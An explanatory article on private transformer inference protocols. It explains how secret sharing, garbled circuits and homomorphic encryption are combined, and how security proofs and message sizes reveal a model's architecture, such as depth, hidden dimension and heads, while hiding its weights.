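# What private inference protocols reveal about a model's architecture

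## Private inference, weights and architecture

Private inference uses cryptography to run a neural network when one party (the server) holds the model, another (the client) holds the input, and neither will show the other what it has. In *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set out the requirement that the server learns nothing about the input and the client learns nothing about the model except what it can infer from the output.

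A law firm might want to summarize a confidential merger agreement using a language model that another company trained at great expense. If the firm pastes the agreement into the company's website, the company can read it, and the firm has to trust the company not to misuse it. If the company sends the model to the firm instead, the firm can copy it. Private inference is meant for cases where neither side accepts these risks. The firm, as client, wants to hide the agreement and the summary. The company, as server, wants to hide the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. It may also want to hide the architecture, which is the number, types, sizes and order of the model's layers and the functions between them. Most protocols hide the weights but reveal the architecture.

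*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 systems published since 2022 and counts 49 that protect both the input and the model. The designers of 55 of the 62 systems assume semi-honest parties, meaning that the client and server follow the prescribed steps but may study every message they receive.

### The cryptographic tools

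Additive secret sharing splits a number into random pieces that add up to it. In arithmetic modulo 100, where only the last two digits count, a client can share the number 7 by drawing a random number, say 58, keeping it, and giving the server 49, because 58 + 49 = 107. Either piece alone could be anything from 0 to 99 and reveals nothing about the 7. To add two shared numbers, each party just adds its own pieces. To multiply them, the parties first need shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, which together are called a Beaver triple. To multiply x by y, they reveal to each other only the differences α = x − a and β = y − b, and then compute shares of c + αb + βa + αβ, which equals xy. With x = 7, y = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12, the differences are 4 and 1, and the sum is 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35. Each multiplication that has to wait for an earlier one requires another exchange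 of messages.

Garbled circuits work on functions written as logic gates. One party, the garbler, picks two random keys for every wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four possible input pairs of an AND gate, the garbler encrypts the matching output key under the two input keys, then shuffles the four ciphertexts. The other party, the evaluator, holds one key for each input wire. It can decrypt exactly one ciphertext, which gives it one output key, but it cannot tell whether that key stands for 0 or 1. It can therefore work through the circuit gate by gate without seeing the values it computes. The evaluator gets the keys for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, which lets a receiver pick one of several messages without the sender learning which one or the receiver learning anything about the others. The evaluator must know which gate feeds which, so it sees the circuit's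 wiring.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on ciphertexts that only the client can decrypt. In a toy version, with numbers far too small to be safe, the client's secret key is 1001. The client encrypts a digit by adding a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key, so 3 might become 3 + 20 + 5 × 1001 = 5028, and 4 might become 4 + 10 + 7 × 1001 = 7021. To decrypt, it takes the remainder after division by 1001 and keeps the last digit. The server, which does not know the key, can add the two ciphertexts to get 12,049, which the client reduces to 37 and reads as 7. The server can also multiply them to get 35,301,588, which the client reduces to 322 and reads as 2, the last digit of 3 × 4 = 12.

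The remainders grow with multiplication. They started at 23 and 14, and one multiplication took them to 322. If the server multiplies by 5028 once more, the remainder exceeds the key and wraps round to 399, and the client reads 9 instead of 6. Real schemes have the same weakness, which cryptographers call noise. They deal with it by bootstrapping, a slow operation that refreshes a ciphertext while it stays encrypted. In CKKS, the usual scheme for language models, one ciphertext holds thousands of approximate real numbers and allows a fixed number of multiplications in a row. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports 13 between bootstraps. Each bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

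### How linear and nonlinear layers take turns

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply by a matrix of weights and add, and nonlinear functions built from exponentials, divisions and comparisons. Homomorphic encryption handles linear layers well but nonlinear functions poorly. Secret sharing handles nonlinear functions better, but computing them requires extra messages between the parties. Hybrid protocols therefore switch between the two methods. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a hybrid protocol for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The law firm's agreement would pass through it as follows.

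The firm generates the keys, keeps the secret one, and sends the encrypted text to the company. The company multiplies the ciphertexts by its unencrypted weights. Suppose one result is 35. The company cannot see it, but it can add a random mask under encryption, say 61, and send the ciphertext back. The firm decrypts it and gets 96, from which it learns nothing about the 35. The two now hold secret shares of 35, again modulo 100. The firm has 96 and the company has 39, which is minus 61. They compute the nonlinear function on these shares and turn the result back into a ciphertext, which the company uses in the next linear layer.

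Each block of the transformer has four nonlinear steps that need this treatment. BERT-base, a text-analysis model that Google released in 2018 and the favourite test case in this field, has 12 blocks, so one pass involves 48 such steps. This kind of protocol is interactive, meaning that the client and server exchange messages while they compute the layers, and the sizes of those messages can reveal the sizes of the layers.

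In a non-interactive protocol, the client sends an encrypted input and receives an encrypted output, so the server has to evaluate the nonlinear functions under encryption too. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server approximates these functions with polynomials. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* that a polynomial needs a higher degree to cover a wider range of values or to keep its error smaller, and that a handful of outlying values inside the network is enough to widen the range for all the others. Without encryption, matrix multiplications take most of a transformer's running time. In *Cachemir*, an encrypted text generator from early 2026, nonlinear functions take more than 70% of the time per token, according to Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *ROSETTA*.

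### Inside a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, d. The vectors pass through a stack of similar blocks, and the number of blocks is the depth, L. Yu and colleagues describe a block in the style of Meta's Llama models, with a hidden dimension of 4,096.

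The block begins with attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Three weight matrices turn the token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The block computes a score between the query and the key of each token so far, and the softmax function converts the scores into proportions that sum to one. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those proportions. Several attention heads do this in parallel. With 32 heads, each works on 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers.

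The feed-forward network then expands the vector to a greater width (11,008 in this example), applies an activation function, and shrinks the result back to 4,096. BERT uses GELU as its activation function. Llama uses SwiGLU, which needs two expanding matrices instead of one, so the choice of function changes the number of weights as well as the arithmetic. Both halves of the block also have a normalisation step that keeps the numbers in a steady range. BERT uses LayerNorm for this, and Llama uses the simpler RMSNorm. Fan and colleagues list a further choice in Llama 3, grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values.

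Some models have many feed-forward networks, called experts, side by side in a block. A small router sends each token to a few of them. The largest such model in the audit by Das and colleagues has 16.4 billion weights, of which about 2.8 billion are active for each token. The number of experts and the number that run at a time are also part of the design. So is the numerical format, meaning how many bits the model uses for each number and how many of those hold the fractional part. In a hybrid protocol, the two parties have to agree on a format before they can share anything. Zhu and colleagues, for example, work modulo 2^43, with 13 bits for the fractional part.

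A transformer's depth, hidden dimension, heads, feed-forward width, activation function, normalisation, experts and numerical format are hyperparameters, which people choose and training does not change. An inference protocol can leak them without leaking any weights.

### Architecture, weights and training recipe

A model's architecture takes far less information to describe than its weights. BERT-base has 12 blocks, a hidden dimension d of 768, 12 attention heads and a feed-forward width of 3,072, or 4d. These four numbers and the names of a few functions determine the shape of all the weights in the blocks. In each block, attention needs four d × d matrices, including one to merge the heads, and the feed-forward network needs two d × 4d matrices. Each block therefore has 12d² weights, or about 7.1 million, and the 12 blocks together have about 85 million.

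Anyone who knows BERT-base's architecture can build an empty copy in a few minutes, but it will produce gibberish until the weights are loaded. Someone who copies the weights as they are normally stored, matrix by matrix, also gets most of the architecture. Hiding the weights is therefore necessary for hiding the architecture, but far from sufficient.

Papers on private inference are inconsistent about whether model privacy covers the architecture. Das and colleagues define model privacy as hiding "the server's weights and architecture from the client", but a few pages later, when they classify real systems, they say that the term refers to the weights and that the architecture usually remains visible. Yu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both assume, including in the security proofs, that the client and server know the architecture. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public too,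 so their system protects only the client.

A company's know-how also includes its training recipe, which covers the data it collected, how it filtered and ordered them, the learning rate, and the rounds of reinforcement learning that followed. Inference protocols don't handle the recipe, because inference computes the output from the input, the weights and the architecture. A client can learn about the recipe only from the model's answers, as any ordinary customer could.

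### Model size and speed in 2026

For about a year, the reference point for non-interactive inference was THOR, a 2025 system that took 602 seconds to run BERT-base on 128 tokens, roughly one paragraph of text, on a single Nvidia A100. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, cut the evaluation time by about half. In November 2026, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, ran THOR's published program through a new compiler without changing its encryption settings or polynomials. It finished in 24.6 seconds on one A100, a 24-fold speedup from better software on the same type of card, and in 4.94 seconds on eight H100s.

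The hybrid protocol of Zhu and colleagues takes 2.1 minutes for the same model and input length on a fast local network and 8.9 minutes on a slow long-distance one. An A100 without encryption needs 4.5 milliseconds, so the protocol is roughly 30,000 times slower on the fast network. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the hybrid was 3.5 times as fast as THOR when both used the same encryption library. The result from You and colleagues has probably reversed that order for now, though comparisons across papers are unreliable here. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their audit and found only one pair whose published figures are directly comparable.

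Models that write text are harder to run privately because they must read the prompt and then run again for every token of the answer. *Cachemir* (2026) saves work by storing the encrypted keys and values of earlier tokens. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128. This would suit a law firm that can put the standard clauses first and the secret ones at the end. Kanpak and Unat let the server choose each next token under encryption, so the client can go offline until the whole answer is ready.

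| System | Model | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | read 128 tokens | one H100 | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | read 128 tokens | one H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | read 128 tokens | eight RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | write one token | GPU | 97 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | write one token | eight RTX 4090 | 33 s |
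| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | write one token, client offline | one H100 | 544 s |

At 33 seconds per token, a 100-token summary would take 55 minutes. Yu and colleagues report a speed-up of 1.5 to 2.1 times over *Cachemir*, which keeps the time within the same order of magnitude. Among interactive systems, PUMA was the first to run a model with 7 billion weights. It divided the work among three parties and needed about five minutes per token, according to the review *From Models to Services* (2026). According to the same review, most evaluations use models no larger than about the size of BERT.

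The size of the models that private inference can handle has grown much more slowly than its speed. Das and colleagues report that the largest conventional model run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights. That record, from 2024, relies on a helper who must not collude with either party, and its timing excludes the preparation phase. The largest models in ordinary use have more than a trillion weights. For a model of 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project between two minutes and four hours per token. The two-minute figure assumes about 1.4 terabytes of key material prepared in advance for each query. The four-hour figure is for NEXUS, an older non-interactive system, and may well be too high now. But even if the full 24-fold gain on BERT carried over to NEXUS, each token would still take ten minutes. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed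 20 non-interactive systems, found them about ten thousand times slower than unencrypted inference, and judged the approach impractical for many uses in which a person is waiting for the answer.

So a company with a frontier model could not offer the law firm this service today at a tolerable speed. The models researchers run this way, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, all have published architectures, which partly explains why so few researchers have tried to hide an architecture.

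## Security proofs that take the architecture as public

In the 2017 paper *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations*, Liu, Juuti and colleagues introduce MiniONN, an interactive protocol, and state in the abstract that clients learn nothing about the model. They later add that they do not aim to protect the sizes of each layer's inputs, weights and biases, or the choice of activation function. Cryptographers would not see a contradiction, because in a security proof "nothing" means nothing beyond the output and the facts that the proof treats as public.

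### What the simulator has to know

A proof of this kind compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which client and server hand their secrets to a trusted third party, who runs the model, gives the client the output and reveals nothing else. The cryptographer then writes a simulator, an algorithm that is given only what the client would know in the imaginary version and must forge everything the client sees in the real one. If no efficient test can distinguish the forgery from the real messages, the client learns nothing useful from those messages, because it could have forged them itself.

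Li and colleagues write the condition as

View_C ≈ Sim_C(x, y)

where x is the client's input, y is the output, View_C is everything the client sees while the protocol runs, and ≈ means that no efficient test separates the two sides.

Random masks make the forgery possible. The masked value that the law firm decrypted, 96, was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. A simulator can draw a random number from the same range without knowing the masked secret or the weights that produced it.

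The simulator does need to be given how many numbers to draw. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (Yang, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives a procedure for linear layers that shows this clearly. Before the real input arrives, the client encrypts a matrix of random numbers, U, and sends it to the server. The server multiplies it by the weights W, subtracts its own random matrix R, and returns the result, which the client decrypts to UW − R. With 128 tokens and 768 outputs per token, as in BERT-base's attention layers, UW − R contains 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers, so the simulator draws that many random numbers and encrypts them under the client's key. For a model with a hidden dimension of 1,024, it would have to draw 131,072.

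Suppose two companies own models with these two hidden dimensions, and both models give the firm the same answer to the same question. Sim_C(x, y) receives the same x and y in both cases, so it produces the same kind of transcript, which has the wrong length for at least one of the models. Read literally, the definition rules out any protocol whose messages grow with the model. It works for such protocols only if everyone has fixed the architecture in advance, an assumption it leaves unstated.

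The repair is to give the simulator the missing facts. A leakage function, ℒ, takes the model M and returns the list of facts that the client may learn, and the condition becomes

View_C ≈ Sim_C(x, y, ℒ(M)).

The client then learns nothing about M beyond y and ℒ(M), the list of what the protocol may reveal. There is no mathematical limit on what the list can include. If ℒ(M) were the whole model, including the weights, the simulator could play the server's part itself, and the proof would work for any protocol, even one in which the server sends the client the weights. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on what is on the list.

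The test does catch real leaks when the list is short. *Popcorn* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes a first attempt at computing ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The server multiplies an encrypted value by a random positive number and sends the product to the client. The client decrypts it, replaces it with zero if it is negative, encrypts the result and sends it back, and the server removes the random factor. The client can't tell how large the original value was, but it can tell whether the value was positive, negative or zero. That depends on the weights, so a simulator given only the layer sizes would get it wrong. The finished protocol uses negative factors as well as positive ones, which hides the sign, and shuffles the values to disguise the zeros.

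Yang and colleagues state their list openly. For BERT-base, it would come to this:

- the architecture, meaning 12 blocks, the order of the layers in each, GELU and LayerNorm
- the dimensions of every matrix, including the hidden dimension of 768 and the feed-forward width of 3,072
- the number of attention heads, 12
- the parameters of the encryption scheme
- the size of every message
- whether each message belongs to the preparation phase or comes after the client's input

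They explicitly do not claim to hide any of this. Their theorem covers the linear layers and assumes that separate secure protocols handle softmax and the other nonlinear functions, so the full system also reveals anything those protocols reveal.

The server gets a list too. The matrix dimensions include the number of tokens, so the company learns the length of the firm's agreement.

### Five protocols and their lists

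Not every protocol makes the whole architecture public. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) describes a protocol for networks that classify images. It reveals the number of layers and the number of nodes, or output values, in each. It hides whether a layer is convolutional, sliding a small grid of weights (the filter) across the image in fixed steps, or fully connected, multiplying the whole input by one large matrix. It also hides the filter size and the stride, which is the length of each step. The paper specifies what is revealed and hidden in its ideal functionality, the formal description of what the trusted third party would tell each side.

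They also point out that MiniONN reveals strictly more, including the filter size. To prepare for a layer, MiniONN's client draws a random vector as long as one row of the server's weight matrix, and the two parties compute shares of the product of row and vector. The client needs to know the vector's length to draw it, so the protocol's instructions reveal that length before the server sends anything. For a black-and-white image, a 3 × 3 filter gives rows of 9 weights and a 5 × 5 filter gives rows of 25.

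Like Gazelle, *Popcorn* declares only the number of neurons in each layer to be public. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues report that MiniONN and XONN, which turns a whole network into a garbled circuit, both reveal the exact architecture to the client. CryptoNets, an early system based on homomorphic encryption, reveals it less directly, because the client has to choose encryption parameters that suit the network and can draw conclusions about the architecture from them.

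| Protocol | What the client may learn | What it hides besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| MiniONN (2017), Liu and colleagues | sizes of each layer's inputs, weights and biases; activation functions | nothing declared |
| Gazelle (2018), Juvekar and colleagues | number of layers; number of nodes in each | filter size, stride, convolutional or fully connected |
| Popcorn (2021), Wang and colleagues | number of neurons in each layer | the rest of the architecture |
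| Polynomial activations (2023), Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues | type and dimensions of each layer; field size; mean and standard deviation of the training set | nothing declared |
| Transformer linear layers (2026), Yang and colleagues | architecture, dimensions, heads, encryption parameters, message sizes and timing | nothing declared |

The fourth row comes from *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (Diaa, Fenaux and colleagues, 2023), which replaces ReLU with polynomials so that the parties exchange fewer messages. The field size in its list is the number of values the modular arithmetic can use, which was 100 in the law firm's example.

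The short lists in Gazelle and *Popcorn* look incomplete. Juvekar and colleagues count activation functions as part of the architecture but don't list them as either revealed or hidden. Gazelle computes those functions with garbled circuits, whose wiring both parties know, so the client almost certainly learns them. In *Popcorn* the client certainly knows the activation function, because it carries out the ReLU step itself.

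A client can also work out some hidden facts from the revealed ones. If a filter of width f moves one pixel at a time across an image of width w, without going over the edge, the output has width w − f + 1. Suppose Gazelle's client sends a 28 × 28 image and learns that the first layer has 2,880 nodes. Five 5 × 5 filters would produce exactly that many (24 × 24 × 5), and no other square filter size up to 16 pixels wide gives a whole number of filters. The client can't be sure, since the layer might be fully connected or have a longer stride, but only a few plausible designs remain. The security proof still holds, because a proof that allows a client to learn a fact also allows it to learn whatever follows from that fact.

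*Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey by Mann, Weinert and colleagues, lists four things a protocol might keep secret: the client's input, the result, the weights and the architecture. Nearly all the approaches it reviews are meant to protect the first three, but only some are meant to protect the architecture. The interactive ones assume that all parties know it. *C2PI* (2023), which aims to protect part of the architecture, also describes existing frameworks as leaking all of it to the client. Mann and colleagues say that non-interactive protocols can keep the architecture secret. The CryptoNets example suggests that this takes care, because a client who never sees a layer may still have to choose encryption parameters to suit it.

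### Numbers that are hard to classify

If the client may learn the architecture but not the weights, the designer has to classify every number in the system as one or the other. A useful test is whether the number would change if the company retrained the same design on different data. Retraining would change the weights but not the hidden dimension. Some other numbers are harder to classify.

A quantisation scale, the factor that turns fractions into whole numbers, is part of the architecture when a person picks it, but it leaks a little about the weights when it is calculated from them. MiniONN multiplies all values by the same hand-picked constant and drops what remains after the decimal point, so with a constant of 1,000, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 123. The client learns nothing about any particular weight from this constant. But many quantised models have a separate scale for each layer,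 calculated from the trained weights. A common 8-bit method divides the largest absolute weight in the layer by 127, so a client that learns the scale is 0.005 knows that this weight is either 0.635 or −0.635.

The coefficients of a polynomial activation can also be either independent of the trained model or derived from it. Diaa and colleagues fit a polynomial to ReLU by least squares and treat the coefficients as public. Anyone who knows the degree and the input range could repeat the fit without seeing the model. If training adjusted the coefficients, they would be weights by the usual definition, and making them public would reveal part of what the model had learned. Even with a standard fit, a designer who chooses the range by measuring values inside the trained network puts information about that network into the public polynomial.

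Image classifiers usually subtract the training-set mean from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. It is convenient to let the client do this before encrypting, which requires giving the client both values, though they are neither architecture nor weights. This reveals nothing private if the training set is a public benchmark. But Juvekar and colleagues motivate Gazelle with a hospital that has trained a network on its patients' retinal scans and wants to sell predictions. The hospital's mean and standard deviation would be summary statistics of confidential medical data, even if they are unlikely to identify anyone.

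The hospital could usually keep them secret at no extra cost. Suppose the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2, and the first layer multiplies the normalised pixel by 6 and adds 1. Then

6 × (x − 10) / 2 + 1 = 3x − 29.

The server can store a weight of 3 and a bias of −29 and accept the raw pixel, though a convolutional layer that adds a border of zeros to the image needs some extra care. Wang and colleagues note that the same algebra can be used to merge batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales values by constants fixed after training, into its neighbouring layers. The client then never learns that the network had such a layer, so the architecture it sees may differ from the one the company trained.

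The proof depends on whether the simulator receives a number, not on whether that number counts as architecture or weights. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit list, like the one Diaa and colleagues give, to simply stating that the architecture is public.

### Why designers accept the convention

Secure computation normally assumes that the function is public and each party's inputs are secret, as Mann and colleagues explain. Private inference fits this pattern if the architecture is the function and the weights are the server's input. Designers can then use existing protocols and proofs almost unchanged. Keeping the architecture secret would mean keeping the function secret, which is a harder problem.

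Public facts also make the computation faster. If two parties hold shares of a number, they can multiply it by a public constant without communicating, since each just multiplies its own share. Multiplying by a secret constant ordinarily takes a joint multiplication and another exchange of messages. Over a connection with a 100-millisecond round trip, one more exchange at each of 100 activation layers would add ten seconds. Designers also adapt the network to the protocol. *Delphi*, a system from 2020, includes a planner that searches for architectures that balance speed and accuracy well, and replaces some ReLUs with square functions, which the protocol can compute faster. The client and server need a different procedure for each function, so the client has to know which one comes next.

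Security proofs take the architecture as public partly because of how the client software is built. In an interactive protocol, the client runs a program that must produce messages of the right shape in the right order, and developers normally compile the architecture into that program. Wang and colleagues mention that Gazelle's implementation depends on the parameters of the specific network and that XONN has to compile the entire network into circuits. A company could try to write one client program for many architectures, but to hide which one is in use, the program would have to behave identically for all of them.

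In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022) say most bluntly that hiding the architecture is possible in theory but "prohibitively expensive", and that people avoid it in practice. They give no figure for this, and their setting is unusual because the owner sends an encrypted model to an untrusted cloud server, so the architecture would have to be hidden from the party doing the computation. They do give figures for hiding weights. By their rough estimate, a homomorphic multiplication takes ten times as long when both numbers are encrypted as when only one is. In a small image classifier, they could reveal up to 80% of the weights with practically no benefit to an attacker trying to imitate the model, and the multiplications ran four times as fast. Most papers declare a leak without testing in this way how much it would help an attacker.

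The convention has also lasted because researchers want their results to be comparable with earlier ones, and because they test on published models whose architectures are already public. Diaa and colleagues justify their assumption as in line with previous work. This is reasonable for a paper about speed, but it doesn't show that a company selling access to a model would agree to treat its architecture as public.

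Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the security firm Pattern Labs studied private inference in protected hardware, where the processor shields a computation even from the operating system. Their paper, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), assumes that the model's owner wants to keep both the weights and the architecture confidential from the cloud provider and from customers who run the model on their own machines. The paper considers homomorphic encryption too immature for inference at the necessary scale, so it doesn't examine what a cryptographic protocol would reveal. But a company with these requirements could not accept a protocol whose security proof assumes the client knows the architecture.

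Juvekar and colleagues answered this objection in 2018. They conceded that Gazelle does not hide the architecture completely, but argued that it hides the parts likely to be proprietary, such as filter sizes and strides. That argument was plausible for image classifiers, but it is much less so for a language model, whose large layers are nearly all plain matrix multiplications, with no filters or strides to hide. Gazelle also reveals the number and size of the layers, which would give the client the model's depth, hidden dimension and feed-forward width.

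## Reading layer sizes from the messages of an interactive protocol

A client in an interactive protocol learns the architecture because it computes half of every layer. It has to draw masks, hold shares and evaluate circuits, all of which require knowing their sizes. *Cheetah* (Reagen, Choi and colleagues, 2020) accepts this leak in protocols of the Gazelle type. The client in these protocols computes the activation functions and the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values into one, so it can learn the number and shape of the layers, though not the weights. In *Delphi* the client also has to generate random numbers for each linear layer, and *SECO* (2024) points out that this alone reveals the number of layers and the shape of each.

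The company usually gives the client the architecture at the start, so the client doesn't have to work it out. *SecMoE* (2026), a protocol for mixture-of-experts models, treats the complete architecture as public, including the number of experts.

A more secretive company could write a generic client program that takes only low-level instructions, such as "draw 98,304 random numbers and encrypt them", without layer names. The law firm would then have to infer the architecture from the sizes and order of the steps. An eavesdropper on the connection would have less information, since ordinary internet encryption hides the contents of messages but not their length or timing.

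### A linear layer from the client's side

In Yang and colleagues' procedure for multiplying by a secret weight matrix W, the client ends the preparation phase with its own random matrix U and with UW − R, where R is the server's random matrix. When BERT-base processes 128 tokens, the layer that expands each token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 uses a U with 128 × 768 entries. UW − R, which becomes the client's share of the layer's output, has 128 × 3,072 entries.

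When the real input arrives, the two parties hold shares of the layer's input, X. The client subtracts U from its share and sends the server the difference, which is again 128 × 768 numbers. The server adds its own share of X to get X − U, then computes (X − U)W + R and keeps the result as its share of the output.

The two output shares add up to XW. The client knows it sent 128 tokens, so it can divide the number of entries in its mask U and in its output share by 128 to get both dimensions of the weight matrix, 768 by 3,072. A generic program can't hide these dimensions, because U must be as large as X to mask all of it, and the client's output share must be as large as XW for every result to have two shares.

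### Circuits and rounds

In a garbled circuit, both parties know every gate. *SOTERIA* (Aggarwal, Carlson and colleagues, 2020) runs a whole network as a garbled circuit, with the client as garbler. The client builds the circuit, so it needs the architecture before the protocol can begin. The weights enter as the server's input bits, and each bit takes one oblivious transfer, so the client can count the weights without learning their values.

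Gazelle swaps the roles, so the server garbles a circuit for each nonlinear layer and the client evaluates it. The circuit subtracts the old mask, applies the function and adds a new mask, according to Reagen and colleagues. The client evaluates the gates one by one, so it can tell a ReLU from a pooling layer by the wiring.

Even the length of the garbled circuit reveals the size of the layer. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the traffic is proportional to the number of gates, excluding XOR and NOT gates, which need no ciphertexts. *CRYPTFLOW2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) puts the communication for one garbled ReLU at 8λℓ − 4λ bits, where λ is the key length and ℓ is the number of bits in each value. With 128-bit keys and 32-bit values, that is 32,256 bits, or 4,032 bytes. A layer with 2,880 ReLUs takes 11,612,160 bytes, so anyone who divides the total by 4,032 recovers the number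 of ReLUs.

With secret sharing, the client can often recognise a function by counting rounds, which are exchanges that must each wait for the previous one. In the protocols of Rathee and colleagues, a 32-bit ReLU takes 7 rounds and 3,298 bits of communication, while averaging a 7 × 7 patch of an image takes 10 rounds and 5,570 bits. A ReLU on ℓ-bit values takes log₂ ℓ + 2 rounds, so 8 rounds would suggest 64-bit values. Garbled circuits need only two rounds for either function, but the circuit for averaging is about nine times as long.

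Zhu and colleagues use three rounds for softmax, four for GELU and none for LayerNorm. They replace softmax with (x + c)⁵ / R_d, where c and R_d are public constants. To get the fifth power, the parties square x + c, square the result and multiply by x + c, which takes three successive multiplications. A fourth power would take two rounds, but a sixth, seventh or eighth power would also take three, so the number of rounds alone doesn't determine the exponent. The client knows the exponent anyway, because its instructions specify which shares to multiply.

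The traffic is also very regular, because a secure program must not take different paths for different private values, or the other party could see which path it took. *HawkEye* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this regularity to calculate a model's traffic from its code, without running the protocol. Its predictions matched measured traffic in five frameworks, including CrypTFlow2 and Delphi. The tool is meant to help designers find the layers that communicate most, but an attacker could run the same calculation on thousands of candidate architectures and look for the one that fits the observed traffic. Ruan and colleagues did not try this.

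### Working out BERT-base from message sizes

Suppose the firm submits 128 tokens to BERT-base without being told which model it is, and each share is a 64-bit (8-byte) number. The firm's program handles arrays of three main sizes.

| Array | Entries | Bytes in one share | What the firm can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 128 × 768 | 786,432 | d = 786,432 / (8 × 128) = 768 |
| Feed-forward layer | 128 × 3,072 | 3,145,728 | width = 3,145,728 / (8 × 128) = 3,072 |
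| Attention scores | 12 × 128 × 128 | 1,572,864 | heads = 1,572,864 / (8 × 128²) = 12 |

The firm doesn't have the labels in the first column, but it can work them out by submitting a second text of 64 tokens. The hidden state and the feed-forward layer have one row per token, so those arrays shrink by half. The attention scores have one entry for every pair of tokens in each head, so that array shrinks to a quarter, 393,216 bytes. The smaller of the other two arrays is the hidden state, which enters and leaves every block. The second text alone wouldn't have been enough, because at 64 tokens the hidden state and the attention scores happen to be the same size.

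The client can infer the model's depth by counting how many times the sequence of rounds occurs. In the protocol of Zhu and colleagues, the client would go through three rounds on 196,608 values for softmax and then four rounds on 393,216 values for GELU, 12 times in all, for a total of 84 rounds. With BERT-large, a bigger version of the same design, each of the three arrays would be a third larger and the sequence would occur 24 times.

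The firm now has all four numbers that describe BERT-base's blocks and can calculate that the blocks hold about 85 million weights. The messages reveal newer designs in much the same way. A SwiGLU layer produces two arrays of the feed-forward width and multiplies them entry by entry, while a GELU layer needs only one. With grouped-query attention, the keys are narrower than the queries. For example, if 32 query heads of width 128 share 8 sets of keys and values, each token has a query of 4,096 numbers and a key of 1,024.

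### Counting ciphertexts

The sizes are less exact when the parties send ciphertexts, because each array takes up a whole number of them. If a ciphertext holds 8,192 values and the input has 128 tokens, each ciphertext has room for 64 values per token. BERT-base's hidden state (d = 768) fills exactly 12 ciphertexts, but a model with d = 705 would also need 12, with the last one nearly empty. The count therefore gives only the value of d rounded up to a multiple of 64.

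| Values per ciphertext | Hidden state | Feed-forward layer | Attention scores | Values of d that fit the hidden-state count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 12 | 48 | 24 | 705 to 768 |
| 16,384 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 641 to 768 |
| 32,768 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 513 to 768 |

The second row matches the counts that Zhu and colleagues derive for BOLT, an earlier hybrid protocol. The third matches the minimum for their own protocol, which stores two ordinary numbers in each slot as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. They do this to save bandwidth, but a side effect is that the count is less informative.

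The protocol sometimes sends more than the minimum number of ciphertexts. Before GELU, the server sends the client 36 instead of 12. The protocol approximates GELU with two polynomials, each on its own interval, and the server sends both results along with the original values so that the parties can select the right one under secret sharing. A client that expects 12 ciphertexts and receives 36 has a good clue to the activation function.

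The firm can also infer d despite the rounding. With 8,192 values per ciphertext, the scores of one head fill exactly two ciphertexts, so 24 ciphertexts mean 12 heads. If the firm assumes the usual feed-forward width of 4d, the 48 ciphertexts for that layer mean d is from 753 to 768. Only 756 and 768 divide evenly among 12 heads, and 768 gives the much more common head width of 64.

The firm would not need these assumptions if the protocol packs values with no gaps. At 128 tokens, any d above 768 would need a thirteenth ciphertext. At 267 tokens, d = 768 gives 205,056 values, which need 26 ciphertexts, while d = 767 gives 204,789, which fit into 25. Two texts of the right lengths therefore determine d exactly. Many protocols leave gaps or round the number of tokens up to a power of two, in which case this method only narrows the range of possible values for d.

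The client can also learn from the size of each ciphertext, which in CKKS is 2 × N × L × 8 bytes, where N is twice the number of slots and L is the number of moduli left. Each multiplication uses up one modulus. With N = 65,536, every modulus adds about a megabyte. The client has to encrypt its share with enough moduli for the server's next stage, so it learns roughly how many multiplications in a row that stage allows for. The server can drop the unused moduli before sending a ciphertext back. Zhu and colleagues do this for speed, and it cuts the traffic for one round trip between the two methods from 10.49 to 6.41 megabytes. It also removes most of what the client could learn from the ciphertext's size about the layers the server has just computed.

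### An eavesdropper on the connection

The security proofs cover what the client and server learn from each other. Protection against outsiders depends on the encryption of the connection, which Yang and colleagues, for example, assume is secure. An outsider who records the encrypted traffic can still see how many bytes go in each direction and when the direction changes, which marks the rounds.

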